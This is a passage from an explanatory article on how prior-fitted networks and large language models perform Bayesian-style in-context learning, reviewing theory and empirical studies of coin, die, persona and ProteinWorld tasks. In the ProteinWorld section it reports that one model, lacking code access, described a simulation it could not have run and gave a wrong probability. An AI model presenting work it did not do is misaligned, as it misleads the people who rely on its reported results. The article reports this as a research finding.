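Task A has exactly the right label rule, but the posterior concentrates on task B, so the prediction is 0.5. Adding more rows concentrates it further on B. A separable prior built from the same input distributions and label rules would also include a task with B's inputs and A's label rule. Kobialka and colleagues prove that if the posterior concentrates on the nearest task under a separable prior, that task has the best label rule the prior allows. Without separability, the loss from choosing a worse rule can be arbitrarily large.

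The theorem shows that this failure is possible but does not show that it is common in real tables. The link between inputs and labels can also help. Kobialka and colleagues trained a PFN called SemiTabICL to learn from extra unlabelled rows, and it was more accurate than a comparable network that used only labelled rows. Whether the link helps depends on whether inputs and labels are related in real data as they are in the prior.

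### A prior over priors

One way to prepare for an unknown source is to change the prior at random during training. *Universal priors* analyses this approach for empirical Bayes. For example, an insurer might know how many claims each of n drivers made last year and want to estimate each driver's underlying claim rate. A driver with no claims probably doesn't have a rate of exactly zero, and the other drivers' counts help show what rates are plausible.

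In the model, each rate θ is an independent draw from an unknown distribution G₀ on the interval from 0 to A. The number of claims follows a Poisson distribution with mean θ, the standard model for counts of independent events. If G₀ were known, the best estimate of θ would be its posterior mean under G₀. Regret is the extra mean squared error from not knowing G₀.

Each training dataset takes four steps:

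1. Draw k possible rates uniformly between 0 and A, where k is about c₀ log n / log log n for a large enough constant c₀.
2. Divide the probability among them at random, with every division equally likely. This gives one distribution G.
3. Draw n rates from G and a claim count for each rate.
4. Train the network to estimate the rates from the counts.

The theorem states that the exact Bayesian estimator for this training prior has a regret of at most

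C log³n / [n (log log n)²]

for every G₀ between 0 and A. The constant C depends only on A and c₀. The bound is within a factor of about log n of the lowest worst-case regret that any method can achieve.

A continuous G₀ is outside the support of this prior, which only produces distributions on k separate values. The theorem still covers it because Poisson noise blurs the rates, so a distribution on a few well-placed values can produce almost the same counts distribution as G₀. To predict well, the prior needs enough probability on hypotheses that would produce nearly the same data as the truth, even if it doesn't contain the truth itself.

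The guarantee requires Poisson counts, a known upper bound on the rates, and a network that comes close to the exact Bayesian estimator. The paper proves that a finite number of training datasets is enough, but the number it requires grows faster than any power of n. It also proves a similar bound for Gaussian measurements, though neither result applies directly to ordinary tables.

In an experiment with 512 counts per dataset, a transformer trained this way had lower regret than a strong standard method that fits G₀ separately to each dataset. The test distributions came from two generators not used in training.

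The trained transformer can also take longer prompts than it was trained on, but it can't make full use of them. It has no information about positions, so its estimates depend only on the proportions of the different counts. Duplicating every driver in the prompt would leave the estimates unchanged, for the same reason that the coin PFN could not count heads. If the network is trained on 512 counts and tested on 2,048, its ideal version uses an α-posterior with α = 512/2,048, which gives each count a quarter of its normal weight. The theorem still guarantees low regret, but the guaranteed level depends mainly on the training length. In the tests, regret kept falling on longer prompts, though the improvement could level off.

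### Related datasets in the prompt

A PFN's weights fix its prior, so a user with different expectations would normally have to retrain it. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, put information about the prior into the prompt instead. Their prompt contains several datasets, each from its own task, followed by the dataset of interest. All the tasks come from the same prior, so the earlier datasets show what kind of task to expect.

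In their main regression experiment, they drew a new number μ between −8 and 8 for each training prompt, then drew 21 tasks, each a vector of eight weights scattered around μ. Twenty of the tasks supplied related datasets of 50 examples each, and the network learned to predict the targets of the last task. For comparison, they used Markov chain Monte Carlo to approximate a Bayesian predictor that received the same data and had to infer μ.

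The network closely matched the Bayesian predictor when μ was in the training range. When μ was outside it and the final dataset had few examples, the network did better than the predictor, whose prior excluded values of μ beyond 8. A network without the related datasets did worse throughout, especially outside the range. In a classification version, the related datasets improved performance when the new task had five examples, but with 20 examples a network without them could perform as well.

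Zhu and colleagues tested whether the related datasets worked simply as extra examples of the final task. They changed only the related datasets and compared the network's forecasts with those of two Bayesians. The forecasts were much closer to those of a Bayesian who knew the true prior than to those of one who treated all the data as coming from a single task.

Networks trained on light-tailed priors could extrapolate to priors with somewhat heavier tails, but not to priors with tails so heavy that the distribution has no mean. Handling those required heavy-tailed priors in training. The Bayesian predictor had nearly the same limit.

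Zhu and colleagues also tested the method on real weather records, where the network predicted air temperature from place, time and elevation. The related datasets came from the same region at other times. Log loss can be negative here because temperature is continuous and a probability density can exceed one.

| Training and test period | Related datasets | Log loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
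| Trained and tested across 2019 | None | −2.02 | 0.004 |
| | Two | −2.33 | 0.003 |
| Trained across 2019, tested on 2020 | None | −2.00 | 0.003 |
| | Two | −2.31 | 0.003 |
| Trained on early 2019, tested on July to December | None | −0.39 | 0.007 |
| | Two | 7.13 | 1.254 |

The related datasets helped when training covered all seasons, but they raised the squared error nearly 180-fold when it covered only the first part of the year. Testing on data from the last two weeks of June would not have revealed the problem, because the version with related datasets did better there. A variant that ignored the order of the related datasets was much less affected, but it too had a lower log loss without them in the second half of the year. A network has to learn from its training how related datasets relate to a new one, and that relationship can change too.

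### Real data in pretraining

Designers can also train on real datasets. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites TabDPT, a model trained on real tables with competitive results, and a study in which further training on real tables improved TabPFN v2. Real tables bring the prior closer to actual data, but they are limited in number and some may also appear in the tests, problems that artificial data avoid.

*Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher et al., 2025) describes a way to train on data from outside an assumed model. Its networks output a distribution over the model's parameters instead of a forecast. The usual training method compares this distribution with the true parameters, so it needs simulated data. An alternative, based on the reverse KL divergence, draws parameters from the network's own distribution and scores them by their prior probability and their fit to the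 data, so it works with any dataset. If the assumed model is linear, training on curved data can teach the network to find straight lines that fit the data well, but the network still can't represent the curve.

### The cost of breadth

A broader prior needs more evidence to identify a task. Suppose each example gives half a bit of evidence for the true task against every other. With 1,000 equally likely tasks, it takes about 10 bits, or 20 examples, to give the true task roughly even odds against all the others together. With a million tasks, it takes about 40 examples. The theory of universal priors gives a similar result. If the prior gives probability e^(−E) to hypotheses close enough to the truth, the main term of the regret bound after n observations is proportional to E/n. Doubling E then requires about twice as many observations for the same bound, apart from logarithmic factors.

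How the designer spreads probability across tasks matters more than the number of tasks. A prior split equally between a narrow family and a very broad one has a total loss at most one bit higher than the narrow prior alone, by the same bound that limits the two-coin predictor's extra loss to one bit. Mixing families is therefore an attractive way to add breadth, but it can also link inputs and labels. Kobialka and colleagues prove that a mixture of two separable priors stays separable only if both have the same prior over inputs or the same prior over label rules. The mixtures behind TabPFN, TabICL and Mitra do not meet this condition.

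These calculations assume an exact Bayesian predictor, and Nagler notes that a simple network gains little from a complex prior. Mitra-v2's results suggest that current models can still benefit from a more varied prior, even without a deeper network.

### What no prior can cover

No prior can predict every sequence well. To beat a fair-coin forecast by 10 bits on a sequence of tosses, a predictor must give that sequence at least 1,024 times the probability that a fair coin does. Probabilities sum to one, so it can do this for at most one in 1,024 of the possible sequences of that length. A broad prior is useful because real data have regularities that most possible sequences lack, but the designer has to choose which regularities to favour.

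A longer prompt also can't help a model choose between two tasks that give the same probability to everything in it. Their posterior odds stay equal to their prior odds, even if the tasks disagree about the query. For example, two rules may fit temperature records from January to June equally well but predict different temperatures for October. Even when the prompt does distinguish between the tasks, more data may not correct the prior. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) shows that existing PFNs can give biased estimates of a treatment's average effect because the data never fully override the prior.

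If designers can anticipate how a data source might change, they can include those changes in the prior. Drift-Resilient TabPFN, for instance, trains on causal models that change over time. But its prior still has to specify which kinds of change are likely, and a real source may change in some other way after the last row of the prompt.

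## Whether large language models update like Bayesian predictors

The designer of a prior-fitted network knows its prior, but nobody knows the pretraining task distribution of a large language model. Researchers therefore cannot compute the Bayes-optimal predictor for that distribution or tell which tasks lie outside its support. Later training, such as instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, also changes the weights for purposes other than predicting text, so the loss identity no longer determines what the finished model should predict.

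Instead, researchers test consequences of Bayes' rule that hold for any prior, or write prompts for which they can work out the exact posterior. Their results bear on three claims that people often run together:

1. As examples accumulate, the model's forecasts follow a curve that a Bayesian predictor could produce.
2. The probabilities that the model states for propositions obey Bayes' rule.
3. The model weighs up the tasks in its pretraining data and averages their predictions.

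Only the last claim is Xie and colleagues' theory of hidden concepts, and the others can be true without it. A model can produce the right curve for a coin by counting heads, without any inference over pretraining tasks. It can also work out a posterior step by step using Bayes' rule, even if its ordinary forecasts do not follow that rule.

### A test that needs no prior

After three heads and one tail, a predictor with a uniform prior over coin biases forecasts heads with probability 2/3. Another head would raise that forecast to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. Since the predictor gives these outcomes probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, its expected next forecast is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as its current forecast.

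This equality is the martingale property. It holds for every Bayesian predictor that treats the data as exchangeable, which means that reordering a sequence does not change its probability. If x is the prompt, z the next token and y any possible value of the token after that, then

Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z) = Σ p(z, y | x) = Σ p(y, z | x) = p(y | x),

where each sum runs over z. The left-hand side is the expected next forecast for y. The first equality is the ordinary rule for the probability of two tokens in a row, and any network that generates one token at a time satisfies it. The middle equality swaps the two tokens, which exchangeability allows. The last adds up everything that could follow y.

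This argument does not depend on the prior, so researchers can use the test on a model whose pretraining distribution they do not know. But passing the test is weak evidence of learning. A predictor that always forecasts 0.7 passes, because it acts like a Bayesian who is certain that the probability is 0.7.

Failing the test also does not rule out every kind of Bayesian predictor. If a source repeats its last outcome 90% of the time, a Bayesian predictor with this information gives heads a probability of 0.9 on the toss just after a head, but 0.82 on the toss after that. The forecast is expected to fall because the order of outcomes matters for this source. Language models are trained on a great deal of text in which order matters, so a model could fail the test by predicting the tosses as if they came from such a source.

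### Continuing the data

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran the first large test of the martingale property in language models. They gave a model a series of observations, had it generate more from its own forecasts, and repeated this many times. If the property holds, the average generated value should stay the same along the continuation, and each value should be as strongly related to later values as to the next one. They compared the model's results on both checks with the range that an exact Bayesian predictor produced under the same procedure.

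The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3 with 2.7 billion and 170 billion weights, GPT-3.5 and, in some of the experiments, GPT-4.

| Data | Length of prompt and continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coins with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 | 50 tosses, then 25 | Most models within the Bayesian range; GPT-4 the main exception |
| The same coins | 50 tosses, then 100 | More frequent departures |
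| Numbers from a Gaussian with mean −1 | 100 numbers, then 50 | Clear departures for every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients with or without a symptom and a disease, described in words | 80 patients, then 40 | Departures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models reported |

The results for long coin-toss continuations are the least informative of these. Falck and colleagues point out that a small chance of going wrong at each step adds up. With a 1% chance per toss, a continuation of 25 tosses goes wrong 22% of the time, and one of 100 tosses 63% of the time. The failures on Gaussian data are harder to explain this way, since those continuations were only half as long as the prompt.

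Falck and colleagues also measured how much the continuations varied, which shows how uncertain the model is about the coin. A Bayesian's uncertainty shrinks at a known rate as the prompt grows. For Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident on short prompts. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3 did better on the coins than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. They suggest that instruction tuning may explain this order.

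They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the models do not consistently act like Bayesian predictors that treat the data as exchangeable.

### Answering one question many times

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved the test from random numbers to ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence* (ICML). They asked Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same question repeatedly, with each answer conditioned on the earlier ones. Because each question had only a few options, they could read the exact probability of each option from the model instead of estimating it from samples.

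In the Llama example, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers drawn independently from the ordinary prompt largely removed the drift, as did further training that pushed the model's early forecasts towards its later ones.

Violations of the martingale property can therefore be temporary, at least in question answering. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that while the property requires a stable average, a stable average doesn't prove that the property holds. The repeated answers also contain no new evidence about the question. A model that made each option's probability proportional to one plus the number of times it had already chosen that option would satisfy the property exactly, though its probabilities would reflect only its own earlier answers.

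The unusual format may have caused some of the drift. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly and 50% when asked for a sequence without starting answers. With five starting answers, its accuracy returned to 78%.

Greater coherence did not always make the model's confidence more reliable. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on these questions was 0.107 for direct answers, 0.197 with five starting answers, and 0.067 with starting answers plus the extra training.

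### Coins, dice and forgotten evidence

The most favourable evidence that large language models forecast like Bayesian predictors comes from coin-flip prompts. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* found that every model tested favoured heads before seeing any tosses. Models without instruction tuning generally gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. As few as three example tosses improved the forecasts considerably, but Llama-3.1-8B still did not fully match the coin's bias after 100 tosses.

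To examine how the models update, the study used 50 tosses from a coin of bias 0.75 followed by 50 from a coin of bias 0.25. It compared each model with a Bayesian filter that gives older tosses less weight. The filter keeps running counts of heads and tails, starting from its prior. At each toss it multiplies both counts by a discount factor γ, then adds one to the count for the new outcome. Its forecast probability of heads is the heads count divided by the total. With γ = 1 it is an ordinary Bayesian predictor for a coin whose bias is fixed.

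| Model | Best-fitting γ | With instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | – |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | – |

The study describes the discount as slight, but it is slight in only some of these models. The filter's total count levels off at 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.88 gives a memory of about eight tosses. A γ of 0.31 gives a memory of about one and a half tosses, and the latest toss determines 69% of the forecast. Such a filter can never settle on a coin's bias, even when that bias is constant. Instruction tuning lowered γ in two of the three pairs and raised it in Mistral-7B.

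*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) extended the test to a die whose favoured face changed after 50 rolls and to Gaussian numbers whose mean changed from 2 to −2. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, each with and without instruction tuning. The best-fitting discount factor γ was below one in every case. The models' divergence from their best-fitting filters was typically less than 13% of the total error.

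That percentage may overstate how good the fit is. The rest of the total is the filter's own divergence from the true probabilities, which includes the errors any learner makes just after an unannounced change. When that divergence is large, the model's mismatch with the filter looks small by comparison.

Discounting can also be appropriate if the source may change. Both studies fitted γ to sequences that did change, so their fits cannot separate forgetting from reasonably allowing for change. Language models may have learned to allow for change from ordinary documents, though a memory of one or two tosses would be appropriate only if the source changed almost constantly.

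The studies reached different conclusions about the role of attention. In the coin-flip study, total attention to a segment of the prompt was unrelated to forecast quality. In the later study, Llama-3.1-8B followed its filter much more closely on the die task when its attention to past rolls was higher, with a correlation of −0.85 between attention and divergence.

Larger models are not consistently better at these tasks. In the coin-flip study, larger models in the Pythia family (70 million to 12 billion weights) showed no clear advantage, and the largest often did worse. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 tosses, one per turn of a conversation, from coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Larger models distinguished the coins more clearly but often gave forecasts too close to 0 or 1, while smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5. The prompt asked for a prediction of the next flip,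 so some of the overconfidence may come from models choosing the likelier side instead of reporting its probability.

### Evidence that adds up too slowly

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found a clearer benefit from model size. They checked whether each model's own probabilities were consistent with one another, rather than comparing them with an outside answer. One prompt introduces a conversation about literature and ends with "My favourite author is", which gives the model's prior odds for Jane Austen over William Shakespeare. Adding a remark that the speaker prefers reading social observers gives the posterior odds. Placing each author's name before the remark gives the probability the model assigns to it when the speaker's favourite is Austen and when it is Shakespeare.

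By Bayes' rule, the change in the log-odds between two alternatives after seeing evidence should equal the log of the ratio of the evidence's likelihoods under each alternative. Imran and colleagues measured the correlation between these two quantities over 6,460 combinations of evidence, context and pairs of alternatives. They tested models without instruction tuning from five families, with up to 14 billion weights.

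| Family | Weights (billions) | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

Across models, this coherence score correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of weights. The slope measures how far the log-odds moved for each unit of evidence, and an exact Bayesian would have a slope of one. Even the largest Qwen model had a slope of 0.48, so evidence that should multiply the odds by four multiplied them by about two. A model that always moved half as far as it should would still get a perfect coherence score, so a rising score does not show that updates are approaching the right size.

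The test also assumes that word order doesn't affect the result. The author's name comes first in the text used to measure a likelihood and last in the text used to measure a posterior. A perfect predictor of ordinary writing could therefore fail the test if people make the two remarks in one order more often than in the other.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) also found that evidence counts for less than it should, this time over many examples. Their prompts held up to 128 questions about whether the model would agree with a statement, each answered as a particular persona, such as a narcissist, would answer it. They measured how likely Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was to answer the next question as that persona would, and also tested Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

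For independent examples of equal strength, a Bayesian's log-odds for the persona would grow in proportion to the number of examples N. Bigelow and colleagues instead fitted

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am.

Here b is the prior log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence (not the discount factor above), and α is how much the evidence's growth slows, as in the formula that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to pretraining. The last term describes activation steering, in which researchers push the network towards the persona by adding a vector of size m to its activations. They interpret this push as a change in the prior, because it shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains.

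The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona to become the more likely response. This is good evidence that the model's probabilities follow a simple curve as the amount of evidence grows. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted the prior and the evidence instead of measuring them, and they used average behaviour, which they note the formula fits better than the raw data. Many learning processes produce an S-shaped curve, so the fit does not establish that the model weighs up hypotheses from pretraining.

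### Probabilities stated in words

A model's stated probabilities can be incoherent even before it sees any evidence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested for this using questions about future events. If someone gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a bookmaker can sell them a bet on each at those prices and profit whatever happens, a set of bets philosophers call a Dutch book.

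Researchers tried to build Dutch books from 30 scenarios with Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. When they asked for the probabilities in separate conversations, they succeeded more than half the time for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked within a single conversation, the success rate fell to 10% for Gemini and about 3% for Gemma. A model can therefore be coherent within one context without having a stable set of probabilities across contexts.

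Next, they had models guess an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. After each answer, they compared the model's stated probabilities with the result of applying Bayes' rule to the model's own judgements of each separate answer. They tested Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, Phi-4, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B. Without a reasoning mode, which lets a model write out intermediate steps, all five models' stated probabilities differed substantially from the Bayesian ones after a few questions. Reasoning helped all three models that supported it, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with Bayes' rule for up to ten questions.

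Reasoning can also reinforce an initial opinion. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of the martingale property that does not require exchangeable data. Before seeing the evidence, a person should not expect their probability for a fixed proposition to rise or fall. For example, someone who starts at 70% should not expect to end higher just because they started above 50%.

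GPT-4o scored the beliefs expressed during written reasoning by six models: GPT-4o itself, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The topics were forecasting questions, contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. The martingale score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in belief from the initial belief. A score of 0.1 means that an initial belief ten percentage points higher predicts a revision one percentage point further upwards.

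The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions that used step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. Higher scores went with less accurate forecasts. Random scoring errors cannot easily explain the positive scores, because an initial belief scored too high by chance makes the next change look too low. Positive scores could arise if models systematically open cautiously and conclude firmly, because the judge may then record growing confidence even when the underlying probability has not changed.

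### Training a model to update

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs inside a model rather than in its output. In their task, a model recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and learns after each round which one the user preferred. It has to infer how much the user cares about price, departure time, duration and number of stops. They mainly studied three versions of Gemma-2 9B but also tested Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B.

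The original Gemma agreed with an exact Bayesian assistant at close to the chance rate of one third. A version fine-tuned on users' true choices agreed 69% of the time, and a version fine-tuned on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed 84% of the time. The loss identity implies that enough training on true choices should also produce a Bayesian predictor of those choices, so the gap suggests that the Bayesian recommendations were easier to learn from.

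Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained linear decoders to read the user's preferences from the network's activations. After four rounds, the decoded beliefs had a KL divergence from the exact posterior of 0.25 in the version trained on Bayesian recommendations and 0.40 in the version trained on true choices. Transferring beliefs from the Bayesian-trained version to the other improved the second version's recommendations, though not to the level of the first. This is causal evidence that the network uses something like a posterior. But the network learned to do this through fine-tuning on the task, so the result does not show that ordinary pretraining has the same effect.

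### Tasks invented after training

Most of these tests provide little evidence about tasks absent from pretraining, because coins, dice, multiple-choice questions and personas are all common in ordinary text. Bigelow and colleagues also tested sentiment labels with their meanings switched, which is less familiar, but judging sentiment is not a new skill. The flight preferences were probably new to the original Gemma as a numerical task, and it did little better than chance.

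The most direct test uses ProteinWorld, an environment that Filbry and colleagues created to put models in unfamiliar situations. For each world, a program draws random probability distributions for the properties of eight fictional protein classes. A language model then invents names for the classes, properties and experiments. The model under test chooses experiments, receives the results and gives a probability for each class. The main tests covered five worlds, with six experiments per run.

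In a smaller example with four classes, one experiment measured a property called the Helix-Torsion Index at −1.47. The exact posterior was 0.967 for the class Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. Gemma-4-31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, but gave the exact posterior with reasoning. Across the full tests, models without reasoning ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. Gemma-4-31B with reasoning matched the ideal Bayesian.

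In a harder version, the posterior had no exact formula, and calculating it required simulation. In one example, Gemini-2.5-Pro identified the need for simulation but had no way to run code. It described a simulation that it could not have run and gave one class a probability of 0.847, when the correct value was about 0.261. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and gave 0.266.

These worlds were new, but the prompt gave the prior and every probability distribution, so the model had to apply a known formula to new numbers rather than learn a new rule from examples. Its success supports the claim that stated beliefs can follow Bayes' rule, at least with reasoning and suitable tools. It is not evidence of inference over pretraining tasks, because those could not have included these worlds.

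To test in-context learning directly, researchers could invent a rule after the model was trained, teach it through examples alone, and compare the model's predictions with those of known rules and of a general method. Wang and colleagues came closer to this with random linear rules, on which Llama-3-8B did little better than chance, but those rules may have been too hard.
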